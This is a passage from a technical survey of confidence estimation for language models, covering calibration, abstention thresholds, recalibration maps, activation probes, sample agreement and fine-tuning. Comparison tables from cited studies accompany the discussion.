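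Miscalibration does no harm when the raw score is already on the right side of the threshold. With a penalty of 0.5, the threshold is 1/3, and the program should give all ten answers whether it uses the raw or the repaired scores. ECE does not depend on the threshold, so it is a poor guide to how much recalibration helps. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pretrained text classifiers on 14 hate-speech datasets at 11 thresholds. ECE barely correlated with the benefit of recalibration, while their threshold-based estimate correlated closely with the benefit of isotonic regression ($r^2 = 0.88$).

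A map is more convenient than a new threshold when the stakes vary. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each question its own error cost $L$ and also charge a cost $R$ for refusing a question that has an answer. The program should then answer when

$$p \geq \frac{L - R}{1 + L}$$

If the penalty is 2 for an error and 1 for a refusal, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and even answers with a 40% chance of being right are worth giving. With a recalibrated score, the program can apply a different threshold to every question. To do the same with a raw score, it would need to find the raw value that corresponds to each threshold, which amounts to fitting the recalibration map.

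It is safer for the surrounding software to apply the threshold than to rely on a rule written into the prompt. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as penalties rose, and their scores on hard benchmarks turned negative.

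### A threshold from twenty labelled questions

Plaut and colleagues tested abstention on their 14 chat models and five multiple-choice benchmarks. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost 1 or 2 points. For each model, they chose the MSP threshold that scored best on 20 randomly chosen labelled questions, then applied it to the rest. They never recalibrated the MSP. The table gives points per 100 questions:

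| Model | Penalty 1, answering everything | Penalty 1, with threshold | Penalty 2, answering everything | Penalty 2, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.0 | 38.4 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| Yi 34B | 37.8 | 39.6 | 6.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 | 38.8 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 34.4 | 35.0 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
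| Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 23.5 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.6 | 21.4 | −25.1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7 | 17.0 | −29.4 | −1.5 |
| Yi 6B | 4.2 | 14.5 | −43.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | −6.6 | 4.9 | −59.9 | −2.5 |
| Falcon 40B | −11.6 | 1.9 | −67.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | −19.0 | −6.4 | −78.5 | −6.6 |
| Falcon 7B | −41.9 | −1.1 | −112.9 | −2.7 |

The largest gains are the least impressive. Falcon 7B gained 110 points at penalty 2, but it would have gained 113 by never answering. A fairer baseline is whichever scores higher, answering everything or answering nothing. Against that baseline, the threshold helped nine of the 14 models at penalty 2, and the other five ended slightly below zero.

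How well a model's confidence ranks its answers limits how much a threshold can improve its score. GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR are about equally accurate, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's MSP ranks answers much better, as described earlier. At a penalty of 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 27.0 with the threshold and SOLAR only 9.4. The gap remained when Plaut and colleagues used more labels, choosing the threshold on half of all the questions, with scores of 27.6 and 8.9. Perfect selection of which questions to answer would have earned each model about 67 points.

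Twenty labels gave most of the benefit. At penalty 2, the average improvement over the better of the two simple policies was 3.8 points with 10 labels, 5.7 with 20 and 7.3 with half the data. A small sample often leads to the wrong threshold, but the mistake usually loses few points. Suppose five of the 20 answers lie between two candidate thresholds, and answers in that range are correct 60% of the time, so the program should withhold them. In about a third of samples, at least four of the five will be correct, and the program will keep answers in that range. This loses an average of only 0.2 points per answer kept, because 60% is close to the break-even point of 67%.

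Small samples caused some harm. The threshold lowered the score in 11 of the 70 combinations of model and benchmark at penalty 1, and in none at penalty 2. The largest drop was for Mistral 7B on ARC-Challenge, where the score fell from 41.9 to 35.2. Eight of the 11 were on WinoGrande, a set of ambiguous pronoun questions on which the MSP was worst at ranking answers. Plaut and colleagues do not report how much results vary between samples of 20, but luck clearly mattered, since Llama 2 7B did better at penalty 2 with 10 labels than with 20.

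Fitting a whole recalibration map can take more labels. For OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 0.75, Moon's recalibrated P(True) gave −4.2 points per 100 questions with 100 labels, +2.3 with 200 and +3.6 with 2,540. The raw score gave −88.7.

### How much comes from the map and how much from ranking

Terven and colleagues measured the two contributions under one abstention rule. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and three scores decided which of the same answers to release. One was the model's raw P(True), another was P(True) after Platt scaling on 500 labelled questions, and the last came from a separately trained selector. The results average two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, on a scale where a correct answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$:

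| Score | AUROC | Points per 100 questions | Share answered | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw P(True) | 0.779 | −7.5 | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| Recalibrated P(True) | 0.779 | +2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 0.852 | +4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Recalibration turned a loss into a gain without changing the AUROC. The selector then raised the gain by about three quarters, answering more questions with fewer errors. Its advantage was clearest at the strict threshold of 0.85, where the recalibrated score released only two of 2,000 answers because almost none had a repaired confidence that high. The selector released 20.9% of the answers, and 11.3% of those were wrong. Only a good ranking can separate out the group of nearly all correct answers that a strict threshold requires.

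### Deciding when to retrieve

Giving a model documents to read before it answers improves accuracy but takes time and money. Xie, Liu and Yao tested whether a model's confidence can be used to decide when to retrieve them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct first answered TriviaQA questions from memory, and the program computed P(True) for each answer. If P(True) was below a threshold, the program retrieved documents, had the model answer again, and kept whichever answer had the higher confidence. The model was right on 54.2% of questions from memory and 72.7% with documents.

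The threshold had little effect on retrieval with the original model. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered retrieval only from 25.0% to 30.6%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

A recalibration map could have supplied nearly all of this control. When Xie, Liu and Yao sorted the original model's answers into tenths by confidence, accuracy rose at every step, from 16.5% to 94.3%, even though the top six tenths all had an average confidence of 1.000. Replacing the confidence of each tenth with its accuracy gives the middle column below:

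| Threshold | Original model | Original model, mapped to accuracy | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 60% | 57.6% |
| 0.9 | 30.6% | 80% | 83.5% |

This calculation fits and tests the map on the same answers, and a real map would need scores precise enough to separate values very close to 1.

Fine-tuning also raised AUROC from 0.829 to 0.908, which no strictly increasing map could have done. But the benefit for retrieval was small. The tuned model gained 8.3 points of accuracy by retrieving for 19.4% of questions, and the original gained 7.9 by retrieving for 21.5%. Xie, Liu and Yao count this as higher efficiency. However, always retrieving raised the tuned model's accuracy by 19.8 points and the original's by 17.8, so both models got a little over 40% of that gain by retrieving selectively. The tuned model's final accuracy was slightly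 lower, at 60.8% against 62.1%, because it answered fewer questions correctly without retrieval. Better error detection also helps only when the retrieved documents can correct the errors.

The last step of the procedure compares confidence with and without documents, so both must be on the same scale. The original model's were not. Among answers from memory, the tenth of answers with an average confidence of 0.23 was right 24% of the time, while among answers with documents, a tenth with an average of 0.22 was right 32% of the time. Applying a single increasing map to both confidences would never change which of two answers the program keeps, but applying a separate map to each could.

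### Matching the property to the use

The table shows what each use needs and what a strictly increasing map can add:

| Use | What it needs | What a map adds |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding answers at one fixed penalty | Good ranking and a suitable threshold | Nothing beyond a well-chosen raw threshold |
| Withholding answers at varying penalties | Good ranking and calibration | The right threshold for every penalty |
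| Showing confidence to people | Calibration, and enough ranking to be informative | Numbers people can take at face value |
| Routing questions between models | Calibrated scores for each model | A fair comparison of expected benefit and cost |
| Combining several sources | Scores on a common scale | Correct weights, with one map per source |
| Reviewing a fixed share of answers | Ranking only | Nothing |

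People who see a confidence score apply their own thresholds. Someone settling a bet might accept 60%, while someone checking a drug dose might want 99%. The developer cannot adjust those thresholds to make up for a miscalibrated score, so the score itself has to be calibrated.

Routing sends a question to a larger, more expensive model when the small one is likely to fail. Suppose both models always answer, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 2, and the larger model is right 90% of the time but using it deducts 0.6 points. If the small model's chance of being right is $p$, switching raises the expected score when $3 \times (0.9 - p) > 0.6$, which means $p$ is below 0.7. The program would never switch with raw scores of 0.99 and 0.90, but if repair changed them to 0.8 and 0.4, it would switch for the lower group.

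Errors of scale compound when a program combines confidences from several sources. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false before it is checked, and two independent checkers each give it a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying their odds gives $4 \times 4 = 16$, or a combined confidence of 0.94. If both checkers report 0.99 when they should report 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.9999.

Reviewing a fixed share of answers is different because the budget sets the cut-off. If a team can check half of the ten answers, it checks the five with the lowest scores and finds three of the four errors, whether those scores are 0.90 or 0.4. The main measure in *UtilityBench* also depends only on the order of the scores, because it keeps the highest-scoring responses and varies the share kept.

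Repairing confidence can change which answers a team checks first if some errors are worse than others and the team ranks answers by expected loss. Suppose one answer has a confidence of 0.99 and would cause a loss of 10 if wrong, while another has a confidence of 0.90 and would cause a loss of 2. Raw confidence gives expected losses of 0.1 and 0.2, so the team checks the second answer first. If repair lowers the confidence values to 0.8 and 0.4, the expected losses become 2.0 and 1.2, and the first answer now takes priority.

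### When the questions change

A map fitted on one set of questions can be badly calibrated on another, which can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose answers at 0.99 are right only 60% of the time on new questions. The old map still assigns them 0.8, so with a penalty of 2 the program answers and loses an average of 0.2 points per answer, even if the 0.99 group is still the more accurate of the two.

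Terven and colleagues applied their TriviaQA map to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, without refitting it. At a threshold of 0.65, the program answered 21.2% of the questions and got 63.2% of those wrong, well above the break-even rate of 35%. Averaged over both thresholds, it lost 3.1 points per 100 questions, so answering none of them would have scored higher. Part of the loss came from exact matching, which rejected some valid answers. Correcting the grades of the answers that a human had reviewed reduced the loss to about 1.9 points.

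The ranking was also worse on NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.648, but poor ranking alone does not explain a loss. With a correct map, the program would answer only when the expected gain was positive, so even with a useless score it would answer everything or nothing, whichever was better. A loss on a large enough sample therefore means the scale is wrong for those questions. The trained selector ranked better on NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.787, but still lost 1.2 points with its TriviaQA calibration.

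The direction of the change in dataset matters. Moon fitted maps on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions and did worse than if they had always abstained. With maps fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the models withheld too many answers, but at a threshold of 0.5 they still did better than with the prompt that told them to answer or abstain.

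## Confidence signals that rank answers better without retraining

A recalibration map can use only the information in one score. A model computes much more than that score contains when it produces an answer, and other methods of measuring confidence can recover some of that information. These methods don't change the model's weights, but they need more computation, more access to the model or more labelled answers than a map does.

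### What a second signal can add

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, give a clear example of grouping loss. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored each answer by its consistency with other sampled answers. The scores were nearly calibrated overall and well calibrated for American and French people, but very poorly calibrated for almost all Indian and Chinese people. No adjustment based on the score alone can correct this, because an answer about a French person and one about an Indian person can have the same score and would be adjusted in the same way. A signal that also depends on the question could separate them.

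Let $S$ be the original score, $Z$ a second signal, $C = P(Y=1 \mid S)$ and $C' = P(Y=1 \mid S, Z)$. Using $Z$ along with $S$ lowers the refinement loss of the Brier score by $\mathbb{E}[(C'-C)^2]$. This follows from applying the earlier formula for merged scores in reverse.

In the ten-answer example, two of the five answers at 0.90 are correct, so their accuracy is 0.4. Suppose a second signal is low for two of the wrong answers and high for the other three. Accuracy is then 0 in the low group and 2/3 in the high group. Refinement loss falls from 0.20 to 0.147, and AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.79.

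Combining $S$ and $Z$ correctly cannot increase refinement loss, but replacing $S$ with $Z$ may increase it, because $Z$ may lack information that $S$ contained. Combining them requires labelled answers, for example to fit a logistic regression with both signals as inputs.

*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) presents a way to estimate the possible gain. A decision tree divides answers with similar scores into groups, and the differences in accuracy between the groups give a lower bound on grouping loss. Chen and colleagues applied this method to language models. By their figures, the groups explain only about 2% of the loss that would remain after recalibrating the birth-date scores, but 28% for Mistral-7B's stated confidence about who composed a piece of music. The true shares may be much larger, because a few groups cannot capture every difference between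 individual answers.

The main candidates differ in what they require:

| Signal | Access to the model | Extra computation per answer | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One pass, or one per candidate answer | None |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Typically 10 to 20 more answers | None |
| Probe on activations | Internal activations | Almost none | Needed for training |
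| Pretrained model's probability | Weights of the base model | One pass of a second model | None |
| Separately trained predictor | Text only | One pass of a second model | Needed for training |

Any of these signals may also need labels for recalibration.

### P(True) and rival answers

P(True) takes one additional pass. Xie, Liu and Yao computed it without worked examples for five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86, and ECE was between 0.18 and 0.41. The scores ranked answers fairly well but were poorly calibrated, which a calibration map can fix.

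One weakness of P(True) is that models tend to affirm whatever answer the prompt contains. Hedna and colleagues therefore compared the model's answer $a$ with rival answers $d_1, \dots, d_K$. On multiple-choice questions the rivals are the other options, and on open questions the model writes four plausible alternatives. Their formula is

$$\mathrm{NormP}_{\mathrm{True}}(a) = \frac{\exp\!\big(P_{\mathrm{True}}(a)/\tau\big)}{\exp\!\big(P_{\mathrm{True}}(a)/\tau\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\!\big(P_{\mathrm{True}}(d_k)/\tau\big)}$$

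where $\tau$ controls how strongly differences between the candidates count. Suppose the model gives its answer to one question a P(True) of 0.90 and the only rival 0.85. On another question, its answer gets 0.80 and the rival 0.10. Raw P(True) ranks the first answer higher. With $\tau = 1$, the normalized scores are 0.51 and 0.67, so the order reverses. No map of raw P(True) could use the rivals in this way.

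The printed formula cannot be exactly what the researchers used. At $\tau = 0.7$, their setting for Llama 3.2-3B, it gives a score of at most 0.81, even with only one rival. Yet they report scores as high as 0.86, even after a recalibration that moves scores toward 0.5. Using log-probabilities or logits in the exponents would allow such values.

The results for Llama 3.2-3B on 2,000 questions were:

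| Score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.576 | 0.170 | 0.292 | 0.510 |
| Raw P(True) | 0.576 | 0.161 | 0.248 | 0.673 |
| Normalized P(True) | 0.576 | 0.065 | 0.223 | 0.694 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.624 | 0.093 | 0.211 | 0.728 |

Stated confidence and raw P(True) had almost the same ECE but very different AUROCs. Normalization mainly improved the scale of the scores and slightly improved their ranking. The answers scored by stated confidence and normalized P(True) were not quite identical, since accuracy differed by up to 1.2 points on individual datasets.

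Most of the improvement in ranking came from TruthfulQA, where AUROC was 0.301 for stated confidence and 0.818 for normalized P(True). The gains on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge were only 0.03 to 0.06. The low value for stated confidence on TruthfulQA may be an artifact of option order, as discussed earlier, so the overall rise from 0.510 to 0.694 probably overstates what P(True) adds on ordinary questions. The other three models gained between 0.03 and 0.09 overall.

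Normalization needs some tuning too. Unlike the temperature used to recalibrate a single score, $\tau$ can change the ranking. For Llama 3.2-3B, AUROC was 0.685 at $\tau = 0.3$ and 0.658 at $\tau = 1.5$. The value of $\tau$ that gave the best calibration ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 across the four models. For Qwen 2.5-3B, normalized P(True) was worse than stated confidence at every value Hedna and colleagues tried.

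Self-evaluation can also rank answers less well than simpler scores do. Liu compared several scores on the same 500 GSM8K answers from Qwen3-14B. AUROC was 0.608 for P(True), 0.724 for the highest token entropy in the solution, and 0.849 for solution length, with longer solutions more often wrong. Keeping only the half of the answers that a score ranked higher raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2% with entropy and to 96.0% with length. Liu sets length aside as a measure of difficulty rather than true uncertainty, but the distinction doesn't matter for a program that only has to withhold wrong answers. However, length does not help on factual questions.

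### Agreement among repeated samples

The simplest agreement score is the share of samples in the largest group of answers with the same meaning. *Semantic entropy* uses all the groups. If group $g$ contains a share $p_g$ of the samples, it is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log p_g$$

and lower values mean more confidence. Ten samples split 7–3 have an entropy of 0.61, and a split of 7–2–1 has 0.80, although the largest share is 0.7 in both.

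Agreement can be a better confidence signal than the probability of a single answer because it counts different wordings of the same claim together. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" split the token probability between them but count as the same answer when measuring agreement.

The AUROC of 0.728 for agreement in the table above is not directly comparable with the others, because the majority answer among ten samples was right more often than the model's single answer. One way to adjust for this is to compare each signal's Brier score with the score from assigning every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy. Agreement improves on this baseline by 0.024 before recalibration, while normalized P(True) improves on its corresponding baseline by 0.021 before recalibration and 0.026 after. The higher AUROC therefore does not establish that agreement is the better signal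 for this model, and agreement requires generating ten answers.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three inputs to a system that rewrites answers with suitable hedging phrases: agreement among 20 samples, token probability, and the confidence that readers would infer from the original wording. After Platt scaling, agreement reduced calibration error the most when the scaling was fitted on the same dataset. The researchers also call agreement the most transferable signal, but when the scaling was fitted on another dataset, token probability reduced the error more in three of six cases. These figures measure calibration, so they do not show which signal ranked answers best.

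The method fails when every sample contains the same error, because agreement is then perfect. Tuning can make perfect agreement more common. All ten samples from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B fell into a single group on 28.5% of Liu's questions, compared with 1.0% for the base version.

Liu attributes the collapse to DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a family of models built on Mistral, the share of single-group questions was 0% for the base model, 1.5% (three of 200) after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% (eight of 200) after DPO. In the Tülu 3 family, the share was only 0.5% after DPO and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B changed much more, but that change reflects all of its post-training, not preference tuning alone.

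The amount of collapse also depends on the measure. The earlier figure of 40% for all 790 TruthfulQA questions came from comparing character sequences, while comparing text embeddings gave 79%. For answers of up to 200 tokens, Liu reports 8% in a test with 50 questions and 33.5% in one with 200. More randomness helps only a little, since 38% of questions still had a single group at a sampling temperature of 1.5. On 200 questions, semantic entropy with a standard model for comparing meanings had an AUROC of 0.511, hardly better than chance. TruthfulQA is a hard case because its questions were chosen to invite the same false answer repeatedly.

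### Probes on internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's activations. For each labelled answer, researchers record the vector $h$ at a chosen layer and token, usually a few thousand numbers, and fit a function such as

$$\hat{q} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Scoring new answers with the trained probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes $h$. The fitted weights $w$ can capture information in $h$ that does not affect the output layer's confidence.

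*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares probes with stated confidence on the same reasoning traces from a Qwen and a Ministral model. The probes had both lower ECE and higher AUROC. They were trained only on TriviaQA, but their ECE changed little on EntityQ, another set of factual questions, while the ECE of stated confidence more than doubled. The best layers were about 60–65% of the way through the network, and performance on new datasets got worse toward the output layers.

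The TriviaQA probe transferred only partly to other datasets. Its calibration and ranking were both weaker on NQ-Open and on SimpleQA, where the models were right least often. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were wrong. A new map fitted on labelled math answers could correct those probabilities, but it could not fix the weaker ranking on NQ-Open and SimpleQA.

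Some probes can predict whether an answer will be correct before it is complete. *LLM Microscope* (2025) did this with classifiers trained on the activations at the first generated token. A program could use such a score to stop a doubtful answer early. But an early probe may mostly detect hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines this in models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, activations did little to improve the ranking of different questions when the baseline already included question difficulty. They still helped distinguish between two answers to the same question, which difficulty alone cannot do.

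A probe might also rely on the topic or wording of a question. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tests for this with a classifier that uses only 200 word features and the lengths of the question and answer. The classifier predicted whether the model would change its answer with an AUROC of 0.564, and whether the second answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.585. Simple wording cues are therefore unlikely to explain the probe results, but subtler properties of the text, which such a basic classifier could miss, have not been ruled out.

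Simple probes do much worse on long reasoning. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared estimators on 347,496 reasoning traces from six open models. They trained on ten datasets and tested on six others, in subjects including law, medicine, finance and mathematics. A probe that scored the reasoning one chunk at a time had an average AUROC of 0.598, slightly below the 0.603 of stated confidence. Networks that combined the activations from all the chunks reached up to 0.659. Testing on new datasets is harder, so these values are not directly comparable with results from a probe tested on its own training subject.

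### Scores from the pretrained model

If preference tuning has distorted the token probabilities, the base model can score the tuned model's answer instead. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens, given the question. This takes one pass because the answer is already written, but it requires keeping a second large model available, and most closed models have no public base version.

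Scoring with the base model undoes any reordering that came from the reward. This helps if the reward reflected style, but hurts if the judges recognized which answers were more likely to be true. Base scores also miss anything the model learned after pretraining.

Even if the base model gives good confidence scores, it may not be worth running alongside the tuned model. In the earlier experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, removing the chat template from the tuned Llama 3.1 70B lowered the Brier score of its P(True) almost to that of the base version.

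Small base models may provide little signal for ranking answers. *Resisting Correction* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.035 between correctness and the highest token probability in the base version of Llama 3.2-3B, over 2,000 samples. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and accuracy is 50%, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.52. The paper's conclusion that token probabilities in models of this size contain no useful signal is too broad, because raw P(True), which is also a token probability, had an AUROC of 0.673 in the tuned version of the same model.

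### Separately trained predictors

A separate model can learn to predict correctness from the text of the question and answer. It doesn't need the original model's activations or probabilities, so it can score answers from a closed model. It can also detect patterns that span a whole solution. Recalibrators that use features of the answer are similar.

One such predictor, a text encoder that read the entire reasoning trace, ranked answers best in the benchmark by Khanmohammadi and colleagues. Its average AUROC was 0.672, compared with 0.659 for the best method using activations and 0.639 for a network that used only statistics of the token probabilities. These averages varied between models by about 0.02 to 0.04, so the order of the top methods is uncertain. None of them can remove most errors without also withholding many correct answers.

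Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the encoder with the best AUROC had an ECE of 0.160, while a variant with an AUROC of 0.670 had an ECE of 0.148. They describe this as a persistent trade-off, but a strictly increasing map could lower the first encoder's ECE without changing its AUROC if suitable labels were available, so these results don't show that the two properties conflict. The bigger problem is transfer to new subjects. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, nearly all the methods had flat reliability curves, meaning that accuracy hardly rose with confidence. A monotone map fitted on medical answers could correct the average confidence there, but it could not make confidence a better guide to which answers are correct.

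The benchmark left out agreement among samples because generating several traces of thousands of tokens for every question would have taken too much compute, so it does not show whether a trained predictor beats sampling on reasoning tasks. In the abstention experiment by Terven and colleagues, a trained selector ranked answers better than P(True), including on a second dataset of factual questions.

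### Confidence before and after solving

For many closed models, activations and token probabilities are unavailable, and stated confidence is the cheapest signal left. Its quality can depend on when the program asks for it. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate their chance of solving a problem without attempting it. The models then solved the problem in a separate prompt. Finally, they saw the question with their answer and estimated the chance that it was correct. Both estimates concern the same answer, so differences in accuracy cannot affect the comparison:

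| Model | Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | TriviaQA | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| | Mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| | Logic puzzles | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| | Mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| | Logic puzzles | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

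The large change is in Claude Sonnet 4.6's mathematics, where confidence was useless before solving and fairly informative afterwards. The margin of error is about 0.09 on each value, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. The second estimate draws on more than the question, because the model can also check its solution for gaps and mistakes.

On logic puzzles, however, the same model's AUROC fell and its ECE rose after solving. The margins of error for the two AUROCs overlap, so the fall is less certain than the gain in mathematics. The increases for GPT-5.4 are all smaller than their margins. Kale also found that confidence stayed high after hallucinated answers, possibly because a fluent solution looks convincing on a second reading. A developer should test both estimates on the intended task. Only the estimate from before solving lets a program choose a model before paying for an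 answer.

### Choose the ranking first, then fix the scale

A signal that ranks answers well can still have the wrong scale, which a calibration map can correct. Hedna and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the normalized P(True) of Llama 3.2-3B. ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.029, while AUROC dropped only from 0.694 to 0.692, probably because each cross-validation fold was fitted with a different temperature. Platt scaling of the same model's stated confidence gave a lower ECE, 0.021, but an AUROC of 0.481. Choosing between the two repaired scores by ECE would therefore select stated confidence, even though it cannot distinguish errors from correct answers.

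Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, show the same problem with five confidence scores. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. The target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without naming it, and the oracle had to name the word. Torrielli et al. tested four oracles on 6,000 samples each, using 20 secret words.

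For the oracle based on Qwen3-8B, the table shows ECE before and after Platt scaling. One test divided the samples at random, so the same words appeared in both halves. The other fitted the map on ten words and tested it on the other ten:

| Confidence score | AUROC | Raw ECE | Repaired, same words | Repaired, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability among the 20 candidate words | 0.940 | 0.078 | 0.016 | 0.040 |
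| Token probability of the answer | 0.840 | 0.255 | 0.018 | 0.128 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.829 | 0.057 | 0.024 | 0.094 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.812 | 0.425 | 0.026 | 0.152 |
| Written number from 0 to 100 | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.009 | 0.219 |

Before repair, ECE ranged from 0.057 to 0.582. After repair, it was below 0.03 for every score on the same words. The written number had the lowest repaired ECE, although it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC still differed widely between the scores.

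The written number and the "very high" label came from nearly the same question about confidence. The oracle almost always wrote a high number, and "very high" was almost always its most likely label. But the probability of that label varied with correctness, which is why it had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.516 for the written number. Where an interface exposes token probabilities, reading them this way can recover information about correctness that the written output loses.

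Restricting the oracle to the 20 candidate words gave the best ranking, with an AUROC of 0.940, but it also changed the answers. Accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 41.4% when the oracle wrote freely, so the AUROC reflects a different set of errors. The method also requires a complete list of possible answers, which an auditor searching for an unknown secret would not have.

Agreement among twenty samples did not rank answers consistently better than one token probability. Agreement had the higher AUROC on two of the four oracles, and token probability on the other two. Agreement's raw scores were better calibrated on Qwen3-8B, but with enough labels, a calibration map can correct the token probabilities using a twentieth of the generation compute.

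On new words, the repaired scores differed much more. The oracle was far more accurate on some words than others, so a map fitted on ten words gave the wrong average confidence for the rest. For agreement, the map raised ECE on the new words from 0.061 to 0.094. Torrielli and colleagues got better results for agreement by using labels only to choose the sampling temperature, so that average agreement matched accuracy. Labels for five words were enough to bring ECE on the others close to the best value they had found.

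## Retraining for better confidence

Retraining takes far more compute than fitting a recalibration map, but it changes the model, so it can improve the ranking of answers as well as the scale of the scores. A lower ECE alone is a weak reason to retrain, because a map could often have achieved it with less compute. A higher AUROC is a better reason, unless it only reflects a change in which answers are wrong.

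### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Xiao and colleagues call their method *calibration-aware fine-tuning*. It further trains a preference-tuned model on multiple-choice questions with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the letter of the correct option. They trained on 3,000 questions from MMLU, the medical benchmark MedMCQA and the science benchmark OpenBookQA. They tested on 2,000 other questions from the same benchmarks and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data.

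On the four overconfident models described earlier, ECE fell from between 0.142 and 0.201 to between 0.024 and 0.065. The table compares this with fitting a single temperature:

| Model | Temperature, same benchmarks | Fine-tuning, same benchmarks | Temperature, ARC-Challenge | Fine-tuning, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
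| Olmo 2-7B | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning did better than temperature scaling on the benchmarks used for training, but on ARC-Challenge it was clearly better for only two of the four models. When Xiao and colleagues measured ECE separately for the probability of each option letter, temperature scaling did better than fine-tuning on the training benchmarks for all four models.

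Xiao and colleagues report no AUROC here either, but they write that fine-tuning greatly reduced overconfidence on wrong answers and slightly increased it on right ones. A monotone map can have the same effect if wrong answers already tend to score lower, so this result does not by itself show better discrimination.

Fine-tuning also raised accuracy, which no monotone map can do, by 1 to 4 percentage points on the training benchmarks and by 2 to 9 on ARC-Challenge. General quality as an assistant changed little for three of the four models, and GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned version's responses in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

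### Whether some models cannot be calibrated

Xiao and colleagues divide models into two regimes. Let $a^*$ be the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. A model with accuracy $a$ below $a^*$ is *calibratable*, meaning it can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. If it is well trained, its ECE is at most $2(a^* - a)$. A model with accuracy above $a^*$ is *non-calibratable*, and its ECE must be greater than zero. For example, if $a^*$ is 60%, a well-trained model that is right 50% of the time is calibratable and has an ECE of at most 0.20.

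To get higher accuracy, Xiao and colleagues trained a second version on the text of the questions as well as the answers, and added a penalty for miscalibration. The algorithm sorts questions into bins by confidence, computes the accuracy in each bin, and pulls the top probability toward that accuracy. Accuracy on the training benchmarks rose from 43–63% to 60–85%. ECE was between 0.047 and 0.099, higher for every model than with the simpler method. They interpret this as the trade-off required in the non-calibratable regime.

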